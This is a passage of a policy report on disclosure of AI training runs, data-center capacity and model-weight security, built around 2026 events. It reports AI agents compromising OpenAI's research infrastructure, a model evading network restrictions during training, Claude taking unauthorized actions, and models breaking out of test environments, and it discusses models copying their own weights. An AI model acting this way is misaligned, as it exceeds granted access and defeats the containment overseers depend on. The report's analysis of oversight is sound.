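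The American date, however, can move a lot with a small change in the company's planning. If managers approved the run two weeks later, on January 18, they would just miss a filing. The department would then first learn of the run on its 46th day, April 15, which is 90 days later than it otherwise would have. The EU deadline would move only to February 1, still a month before the start.

The American filing also depends on whether the company counts the reinforcement learning, since pre-training alone stays under 10^26. A company that planned only the pre-training would have nothing to declare in January or April. If it then decided on April 20 to add the reinforcement learning, it would pass the threshold on May 19 and report this on July 15, 57 days after the crossing and 18 days before release. The system is meant to give notice of plans, but in this case the report would come after the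 crossing because the threshold is so close to the size of the run.

The developer largely decides how much warning remains after training ends. The ten weeks in the calendar are an assumption, and actual gaps vary a good deal. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI" with its next frontier AI model*, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it built on GPT-3.5, that November. Release may also be the wrong event to count back from. A government worried about theft, or about what the model does inside the company, would count back from June 1 at the latest, which would give it 137 days from the January filing instead of 199.

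### Who should receive the dates

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training. They also promised to give trusted actors, including their home governments, the details that they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what this could mean before a run begins. He lists eight things a company could share, starting with the expected start and end dates and the expected compute. The others are:

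- a description of the training data
- the expected capability level
- plans for monitoring the model during training
- the location, ownership and power source of the cluster
- security measures
- who will evaluate the model, and how many weeks they will have to do it

Belfield argues for reporting dates early mostly because it helps governments prepare. Government testers can keep staff free for the week when training ends, and cyber agencies can help protect the run from spies while it is under way. He thinks the burden on companies would be small because they already have all the information. That is clearly true of the dates, but less clearly true of the expected capability level, which somebody has to forecast.

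He is clearest about who should receive information that could help an attacker if published. The public would get a statement that the company's security is good enough to meet its commitments, while the home government would get the details. He sees little reason to keep the evaluators' names secret, since companies publish them after training anyway. He takes no side on whether to publish dates. Competitors could use them to guess at release plans and costs, but schools and job centers could use them to prepare, and he says companies must weigh that risk against the benefit. Giving the government exact dates and everyone else a rough season would seem to address most of both concerns.

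Only a few governments would count as a "home government," though. The rest would get only the public version, no matter how many of their citizens used the model.

Belfield also wants governments to compare the reported items with one another, because run length, compute, data and expected capability should be roughly in proportion. Such comparisons catch mistakes and careless lies, but a company that wanted to mislead could use the same proportions to produce false figures that agreed.

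### Where dates lose their meaning

The end of training is the least certain date on the list. The invented run has two possible ends, April 25 and May 24, and the 10^26 threshold falls between them. If the developer continues reinforcement learning after release, training has no real end. This uncertainty matters more when a rule sets a period that begins on that date, because whoever decides when training ended also decides when the period expires. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes such a rule, which Anthropic adopted for itself in November 2026. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable.

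Interruptions can make it unclear when a training run ended. When a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the scheduling software may record two jobs. Under a rule that applied to each continuous run, a training effort of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that was interrupted halfway would count as two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, both below the American threshold. The EU avoids this by adding up all the compute that went into the model.

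Names are also an unreliable way to match a training run to a released model. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, but the announcement gave neither a day nor a name that anyone could later match to a product. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on August 28, 2026, and released its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company had built Astra on its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the runs it had held back as being for "future versions of Astra", which suggests that the run restarted in August did not produce the model released six days later.

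A developer can also replace the weights behind a product without changing its name. If the invented company swapped in a further-trained version on September 10, the official release date would still be August 2, and results from an August test would apply to a model that customers no longer used.

Much of this confusion would go away if each report included a permanent identifier for the run and named the saved copy of the model that the run started from. Officials would then have to decide how large an update must be to require a report, because a company that retrains every week would otherwise send them 52 reports a year.

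### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted its most advanced training twice in 2026, and the public learned the dates late and piecemeal. The first interruption came after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 the company shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

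On August 10, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on Astra. OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. It gave no start or end date but described the pause as already over. If the pause began on July 20, it ended around August 3, about 15 days before OpenAI announced it, though people often call it the August pause.

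The word "pause" covered several stoppages. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that had not yet moved to more secure systems, but smaller-scale training was under way. OpenAI added in a September account that the pause had not halted all research. Whether OpenAI had stopped training in mid-August therefore depends on which job is meant.

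The second interruption came in September, after a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced the pause within days, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, described it as the second in three months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23, so for three weeks the public had good reason to think the pause was still in force.

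| Event | Date | When OpenAI made it public |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning starts | Not given, probably about July 20 | August 18, after the pause had ended |
| Large reinforcement-learning run restarts | August 28 | Early September |
| Second pause starts | September 20 | Late September |
| Second pause ends | October 1 | October 23 |

Sources disagree even on the September start date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, from a syndicated feed, dates the incident to September 2, while the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) gives September 20. The later date is almost certainly right, because The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming on October 1, 11 days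 after the pause began. The earlier date is probably a typo that left out the zero. Readers could catch the mistake only because OpenAI gave both an end date and a length for this pause, which it did not do for the first one.

Neither notice system would have helped much with the September pause. The Commerce proposal's quarterly filings covered planned runs, and the whole pause fell between two filings. Article 52 requires a notice about the threshold but does not itself require one when training stops or resumes. The pause also lasted only 11 days, less than the two weeks the article allows for a notice. To learn about pauses while they were happening, officials would need a deadline of a few days or someone inside the company.

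Anthropic's record is similar. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that the company had paused some of its training, which it too disclosed afterwards. It then postponed a run that had not begun. Its October 26 prospectus mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in pre-training a new base model. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the start had moved "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), which could mean a delay of anywhere from 42 to 91 days. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei also said that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

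Tech Trenches objects that no one can audit the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see the day when pre-training starts. The writer still believes the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The objection seems right about the length of the delay, but an advance filing could largely have answered it. Under the Commerce proposal, a July filing would have covered runs planned up to mid-January. If Anthropic was already planning a November start by then, officials would have had that date on file three months before the company told investors about the delay. Amodei's proposals for legislation, as summarized in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), include a risk assessment before each new training run and another before internal use. If companies had to date those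 assessments and file them when they wrote them, someone outside the company would have a record of each large run before it began.

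## Data centers: location, capacity and ownership

A developer can keep a training plan private, but carrying it out requires a data center, and the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city. Their owners clear land, apply for permits and install rows of cooling equipment before training can begin. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

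Land clearing began in February 2025 next to an existing building at Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first working chips to about October of that year. A government watching the site would have had nearly eight months' notice of the new capacity, but no information about any particular model.

Plans show capacity further into the future, but less reliably. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts (MW) in 2028, more than twice the capacity of any site it tracks today. Microsoft already paused construction of the site's second phase once, in January 2025.

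### What a site report can contain

An owner can report all of the following facts without testing a model. Each has at least one other record to check it against.

| Fact | Second record | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Satellite images, building permits | Images show the building but not what runs inside |
| Owner | Permit applications, tax agreements | The applicant may be an unfamiliar subsidiary |
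| Tenant | Rental contracts, stock-market filings | Contracts are often secret |
| Power capacity | Air-quality permits for generators, grid-connection requests, images of cooling equipment | Plans change, and backup generators may cover only part of the load |
| Power drawn | The utility's meter readings and power contract | The utility may not meter a power plant on the site |
| Chip types and numbers | The chip maker's sales records | A sale identifies the buyer but not always the building |
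| Network speed | Invoices for network equipment | Outsiders can rarely see it, and owners can upgrade it |
| Date of operation | Drone and thermal images, electricity bills | Large sites open in stages |

Two honest reports of a site's power can differ considerably, depending on what they measure. "IT power" covers only the computing equipment. Total capacity also includes cooling and other overheads, and Epoch AI estimates that it is 20 to 50 percent higher. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A reporting form would have to specify which figure to give.

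Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 combines two B200 chips, so "100,000 GB200s" could mean 100,000 chips or 200,000. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean single chips, but an official form could remove the ambiguity by asking for the part number.

Grid-connection requests are early evidence, but they greatly overstate what companies will build. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) reported that large customers had requested 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid by late July, more than five times the state's record demand. About 90 percent of the requests came from data centers. Most of these projects will surely never be built at the requested size.

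### The threshold for a computing cluster

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report computing clusters and training runs on the same quarterly schedule, but the rule apparently never took effect. According to the Federal Register, a company would have had to report a cluster if the machines in it were connected by network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and the cluster's theoretical maximum speed was above 10^20 operations per second.

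To convert that speed into something visible from outside, take a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic:

10^20 FLOP/s ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s per chip = 100,000 chips

100,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts per chip = 140 MW

The H100 itself draws up to 700 watts. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) roughly double a chip's rated power to allow for the rest of the server, the network switches and storage, which gives about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. They then add about 10 percent for cooling and other losses in the building, which would bring the total to about 155 MW. For the first Colossus site, they estimate 200,000 chips and 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

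The invented model from the earlier sections was trained on 50,000 such chips. Their combined peak is 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half the cluster threshold, and they draw about 70 MW. Training still used 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold for models. The developer would have had to report the training run, but nobody would have had to report the cluster, so officials would have had no cluster report to compare with the developer's filing.

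A cluster below the cluster threshold can train a model above the model threshold because the first is based on computing speed and the second on total operations, which also depend on training time. A cluster just below 10^20 FLOP/s, running at 40 percent of its peak for a year, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, more than twelve times the model threshold. To cover every cluster that could pass 10^26 operations within 100 days at 40 percent of peak, the department would have needed a threshold of about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, equivalent to 29,000 chips or about 40 MW.

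The proposal also didn't specify the number format. If the hypothetical chips, like H100s, are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, 50,000 of them would perform exactly 10^20 operations per second. The rule applied only above that figure, so it still wouldn't cover the cluster, but it would if the cluster had one more chip.

As chips improve, smaller data centers can reach the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, 10^20 operations per second takes about 70 MW of H100s. At Colossus 2, which has newer chips, it takes about 43 MW, calculated from Epoch AI's figures. Over time, a threshold set in operations per second therefore covers smaller buildings, while one set in megawatts allows more computing below the limit.

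The network condition would have been the easiest part to avoid. A company could put 80,000 chips in each of two halls, connect the halls with a slow link and report neither. Pilz and colleagues estimate that replacing an inadequate network usually costs only 10 to 20 percent as much as the whole system. The company could therefore join the halls later, and officials would learn of a 160,000-chip cluster long after construction ended.

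### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Epoch AI works out the capacity of data centers from public evidence, mostly without their owners' help. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They distinguish AI data centers from warehouses by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. Then they estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

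IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is there because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Epoch AI estimates each unit's capacity from the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products.

Researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, at one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

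When the researchers know how many chips a site has, they estimate its power by multiplying that number by the power each chip's server draws and adding 14 percent for other computing equipment. They trust this method more, but for most sites they have to infer the number of chips from the power instead. They assume that a building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened, so the chip count can be wrong if the power estimate is wrong or if they guess the wrong chip.

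By Epoch AI's own analysis, about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that means about 360 to 700 MW. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data.

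Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a larger error. The researchers first treated the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin as cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. The model cannot handle Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI has published its general method but not detailed instructions for analyzing the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

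Colossus 2 is one of the better-documented sites. Epoch AI estimated its IT power at about 946 MW in August 2026, based on SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, which described three phases with about 210, 220 and more than 400 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI took this to mean power for the chips' servers, about 830 MW in total, and added 14 percent to reach 946 MW. The prospectus described the last phase as a planned expansion, so Epoch AI looked for signs that SpaceX had completed it. It found enough cooling for about 850 MW and enough gas turbines for about 900 MW. Both figures are a little low for a 946 MW site, but they strongly suggest that the expansion had happened.

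By November, Epoch AI ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first by power, with 1,037 MW. Its lead over Colossus 2 was about 10 percent, which is too small to establish which site is larger. Colossus 2 still had more computing capacity, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s compared with about 820,000 at New Carlisle, because the two sites use different chips.

### How much outsiders have found

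Epoch AI's database covered 96 data center sites in late November 2026. Earlier that month, Epoch AI estimated that the sites in the database held 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. Much of the rest is probably in sites below 100 MW, which are harder to find.

Pilz and colleagues had less success with an earlier method that relied mainly on company announcements, published lists and automated web searches. Their dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 covers an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global capacity. They could plausibly match about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a supercomputer, but found official confirmation of which system was used for only about a third of the runs.

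The data's coverage depends heavily on which companies choose to announce their installations. The data cover about 43 percent of Meta's reported H100s, 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. Nvidia and its customers gain from announcing a big installation, while a company that makes chips for its own use has less reason to.

Publishing this kind of evidence can also cause its sources to disappear. Pilz and colleagues withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because someone had removed Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports, or replaced them with malware. In 2022, China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, after earlier announcements had led to American sanctions. A government may therefore learn more by keeping some of its checks private.

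### Which disclosures are compulsory

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to disclose information every year, including their owner, operator, municipality, start date, installed power and energy use. Trade secrets are exempt. The list covers much of what a government would want to know about a site, but not its chips or tenants.

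The US federal government has been slower. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects the country's energy statistics, began with voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. The EIA (2026) identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia, and asked each about the energy use of at least one data center. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley wanted a compulsory survey. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centers, and published the EIA's commitment to develop a compulsory survey.

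The EIA proposed a survey of data center energy use on November 27. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would be annual, apply to data centers of 1 MW or more and have about 1,400 filers. One megawatt powers only about 700 H100s, so the survey would cover any site large enough for frontier training. Public comments are due by January 26, 2027, and the plan could still fail. The agency used emergency powers to begin a survey of cryptocurrency miners in 2024, but it was later halted, according to the journalist Laila Kearney.

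Other federal rules may come sooner. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news item relaying an American legal publisher, reports that Congress passed an act on December 1 requiring the agency to add computing sites to an existing form. It also reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a proposal for utilities to list customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. If that is right, the register would include the hypothetical 70 MW cluster, which the AI reporting rule would have missed.

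Texas has gone furthest of the states whose rules this report covers in detail. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals for large new data centers on the state's main grid until officials had audited them. The grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions, including some about ownership and controlling interests, to 461 projects of at least 25 MW and required each to attest that its answers were accurate. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported a 95 percent response rate. Needing the state's approval to connect probably made developers more willing to respond, since they had ignored earlier state surveys about water.

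The main proposal in Congress for public reporting is H.R. 9183, introduced in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the bill would require AI sites above 50 MW to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the agency would publish everything except confidential commercial information. A 2024 bill would have made reporting voluntary.

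Supporters of these measures are mostly concerned with electricity bills, water and pollution. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the first Colossus site, where it says xAI ran 20 gas turbines without permits. The public learned of the turbines only because civil society groups paid for flights over the site. Checking a site's permits can miss equipment like this, because a company that doesn't apply for a permit leaves no permit record.

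### Security and trade secrets

According to the AI Now Institute's *Establish Federal Oversight and Transparency Mechanisms*, data center companies argue that disclosure would help competitors, threaten national security and weaken their position in tax negotiations. The institute is a critic of the industry and may not have presented the companies' argument at its strongest, but the Texas audit drew similar complaints. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, told Texas Public Radio that companies would find the questions about finances and ownership "very, very intrusive" and that some might build elsewhere.

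ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked permission to publish some of them. By December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they were willing. ERCOT thought companies were worried about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county.

Keeping locations secret does little to protect the largest sites, which anyone can already look up on Epoch AI's website. The security case for keeping tenants' names secret is stronger, because a spy who wants to steal a model gains more from learning which building holds it than from learning that the building exists. But the tenant's name is also the most useful fact for connecting a site to a developer. A confidential filing to the government would resolve much of this conflict between security and disclosure, provided the government can protect its own files.

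The trade-secret argument is weaker for total chips and power, given that SpaceX published both in its prospectus. Collins argues in *The Data Center Industry Needs Its Own FracFocus-Style Transparency Initiative* that companies mainly fear being the only one to disclose, and that a shared registry would remove this fear, as one did for oil and gas companies. The AI Now Institute's *Amend State Transparency Laws to Ensure Public Disclosure* goes further and proposes forbidding trade-secret exemptions for information in companies' applications, such as energy use.

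### Tenants, foreign sites and split training runs

Even a complete site report would not show which model the chips are training, or whether they are serving customers instead. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use it too. For Google's Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names Google DeepMind as the user and marks the entry "speculative".

At the largest sites, a reportable training run can be a small part of the workload. The hypothetical run would need less than 5 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity for 56 days, and ordinary changes in the site's other work could easily hide it. Hourly meter readings might help a little, since customer demand rises and falls during the day, but an owner can fill the quiet hours with other work.

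The Commerce proposal did not require a cluster's owner to name its tenants, though officials could have asked. It also left unclear whether renting chips counted as "coming into possession" of a cluster. If renting did not count, Anthropic's use of the chips in Memphis might not have appeared in any cluster report.

Foreign sites are even harder to report on. The proposal covered the foreign branches of American companies, but apparently not a foreign company's data center abroad, even if every tenant was American. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, has about 473 MW of IT power, ranking it fifth in Epoch AI's database. An American survey of domestic data centers would not include it, and local permits vary so much between countries that satellite images may be the best evidence available.

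Developers can also split a run between campuses, as Pilz and colleagues say Google DeepMind and OpenAI have done. If the invented developer used two campuses with 25,000 chips each, each would draw about 35 MW, too little to be listed on a register that starts at 50 MW. The proposed federal energy survey would include both, but as two unrelated entries. The Commerce proposal set no maximum distance between machines, so two campuses with a fast enough link could have counted as one cluster. Even combined, though, these two would reach only half the threshold.

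Pilz and colleagues project that, on current trends, the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts of power by 2030, more than any existing industrial facility. They expect the difficulty of getting that much power in one place to push developers toward splitting training runs across several sites. An official trying to follow such a run would need the developer to list every site it used.

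## Security of model weights and reports of incidents

A developer that works at several sites usually has several copies of a model's weights, and a thief needs only one. The developer can count the copies because they are files, but the techniques behind the model are harder to report on. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), these techniques sit in code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

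### What a developer can report

A developer can take each of these facts from its own files. The last column gives an ordinary way to test it.

| Fact | Record behind it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the copies are | Inventory of storage systems and sites | Search other systems for files of that size |
| Who can read them | Access lists and logs | Try an account that the system should refuse |
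| Encryption | Storage settings, list of key holders | Try to read a stored copy without the key |
| Limits on outgoing data | Network settings | Send out a harmless file of the same size |
| Checks on insiders | Personnel files, approval records | Have an employee request access they should not get |
| Outside audits | Contracts and the auditor's reports | Ask the auditor for the original |
| Known intrusions | Incident log | Compare it with the records of victims and cloud providers |

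The number of people who can read the weights can understate access, because programs read them too, and people who can edit those programs may be able to reach the weights that way. A company might truthfully report that twelve people can read the weights while another 300 can edit the program that loads the model, so an official would need both numbers.

Encryption protects a stored copy, but the developer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Limits on outgoing data matter more at that point, and their value depends on the rate. Suppose the invented model from the earlier sections has two trillion parameters in total and stores each in one byte. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits:

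at 1 billion bits per second: 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

at 10 million bits per second: 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days

The lower limit gives the security team more than two weeks to notice the theft, while under the higher one a thief could copy out the whole file overnight. A report that a limit exists is therefore of little use unless it gives the rate. The developer also can't apply the lower limit everywhere, because servers that answer customers have to send text out. Sending a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, already takes 32 million bits per second.

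### Whether the protection is enough

A company that reports a limit on outgoing data may mean that the limit is switched on, that it stops large files, or that it would stop the people likely to try to steal the weights. Checking the settings is enough to establish the first. The second requires a test, and the third also requires specifying the attacker.

Most of the law deals with the easier claims. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it, as Kodama and Chen explain. A company with modest defenses complies if it describes them accurately. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed their own safety framework, which would have to cover cybersecurity.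 The very largest would also need a licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether the framework was adequate. The bill would forbid developers from making the annual auditor's fee depend on the result.

Security specialists often judge whether security is adequate using the five levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The RAND team estimated how feasible each was for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

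| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort, or not aiming at this company in particular |
| 3 | Organized cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The claim is weaker at level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centers, describes defenses that "could plausibly thwart" such operations. A stronger claim would be hard to justify, because a developer cannot hire a leading intelligence service to test its defenses with a full-effort attack.

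No independent rating of the leading developers on this scale appears to be public. The best available substitute is their commitments, which do not show how secure they actually are. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. It requires them to set a security goal that covers at least non-state attackers and insiders (roughly level 3) and to take measures adequate to meet it.

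### What an ordinary audit can settle

Security testers have an advantage over people who evaluate AI models because they can usually tell whether they succeeded. If a tester manages to copy a dummy file to their own laptop, the control protecting it has failed, and nobody has to debate what the test measured. The company can then fix the problem and have the tester try again. Banks and software companies have paid for this kind of work for decades.

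A failed break-in is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the testers may have lacked time or skill. A useful audit report would state who tried, for how long, and what access they started with.

An ordinary audit could have prevented some of the incidents in 2026. Models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organizations' systems during security tests. The Next Web reports that both developers had used the same testing contractor, Irregular, and that its test environments were still connected to the public internet. Irregular told Reuters that the environments were misconfigured and that the models had not escaped from them. If so, the barrier people were relying on did not exist, and a network engineer could have discovered this without knowing anything about AI.

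Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, so even a company with expertise in security can evidently make a basic mistake. A developer that reported only on its own systems would also have left out the contractor's. A reporting form should therefore include a question about who else runs the models, and where.

### When the model is the intruder

The EU's code of practice treats a model that copies its own weights out of the company as an insider threat. Some insider controls, such as background checks, make no sense for a model, but others still work. For example, a rule that two people must approve every transfer of the weights also covers transfers requested by a model.

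Such controls are much harder to test. The result of a break-in test depends on the skill of whoever attempts it, and when the intruder is the developer's own model, that skill is one of the capabilities that evaluators struggle to measure. If human testers fail to get out of a test environment in June, that is weak evidence about whether a model that finishes training in August could get out. The developer can ask the model itself to try, but it may fail because it had poor instructions or too few attempts, so the claim that the control works still depends on AI evaluation.

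Developers also give their agents legitimate access to company systems, where the agents write code and start jobs. In July, agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, complained that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Even an honest company can therefore submit an incomplete list of intrusions.

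An auditor can check an agent's permissions without knowing how capable the model is. The auditor can establish which systems the agent's account can reach, whether it can change the logs that record its actions, and how quickly staff can cut its network connection. These facts do not prove that the defenses are strong enough, but they limit how much security depends on the model's skill. For example, it is safer to run a capable agent on a machine with no outside connection than on one with a well-designed filter.

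### The European Commission's first requests

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because Borak (2026) reported on them on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

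More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received a request. Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq instead reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. Virkkunen's figures are round, but she was in a better position to know.

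Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Euractiv, describes the safety questions. They covered:

- cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure
- measures to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model
- the access that outside evaluators get, and what the developer does about their recommendations
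- monitoring of the model after release

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Commission also asked whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. A developer can describe the environment from its records, but it cannot know that a model will never get out. The question about evaluators' recommendations is better for a regulator to ask, because the developer can answer with a list of recommendations, dates and changes that the evaluators can confirm.

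In its letters about training, the Commission asked companies how they complied with EU copyright rules and requested detailed summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent these letters to companies that had neither published a summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Each request must include a deadline and a warning of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Companies with inadequate safeguards risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports.

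On October 9, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. A month later she told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analyzing their responses. On November 6, 74 days after the first letters, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved.

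The regulator was asking these basic questions even though it had already received incident reports. Virkkunen said the reports had not given her officials an overall picture, and that they had learned of some cases from the press. If each company had kept a numbered list of its incidents, with the date, place and model for each, it could have answered most of the questions in a day.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and several lawyers think this excludes tests. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could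 ask about a weak test environment only after a model had gotten out of it.

### Representative Khanna's letters

American lawmakers have asked for similar information but have less power to obtain it. On September 30, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper first reported the letters for Reuters (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, in French translation). Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to model weights, and for details of the defenses against such attempts. He argued that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model. The companies did not immediately comment, and Khanna, as a member of the minority party, cannot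 compel them to answer on his own.

Khanna asked specifically about theft of the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling American models, which does not require the weights. According to Alper, few cases of stolen weights are known. That could mean the defenses are good, or that companies have missed thefts or kept quiet about them.

The term "attempt" also needs a definition. Automated programs probe large companies' networks constantly, so one company could report millions of attempts while another with the same defenses reports three. Officials would get more comparable answers if they asked how many times an intruder had reached a system that stores weights or can read them.

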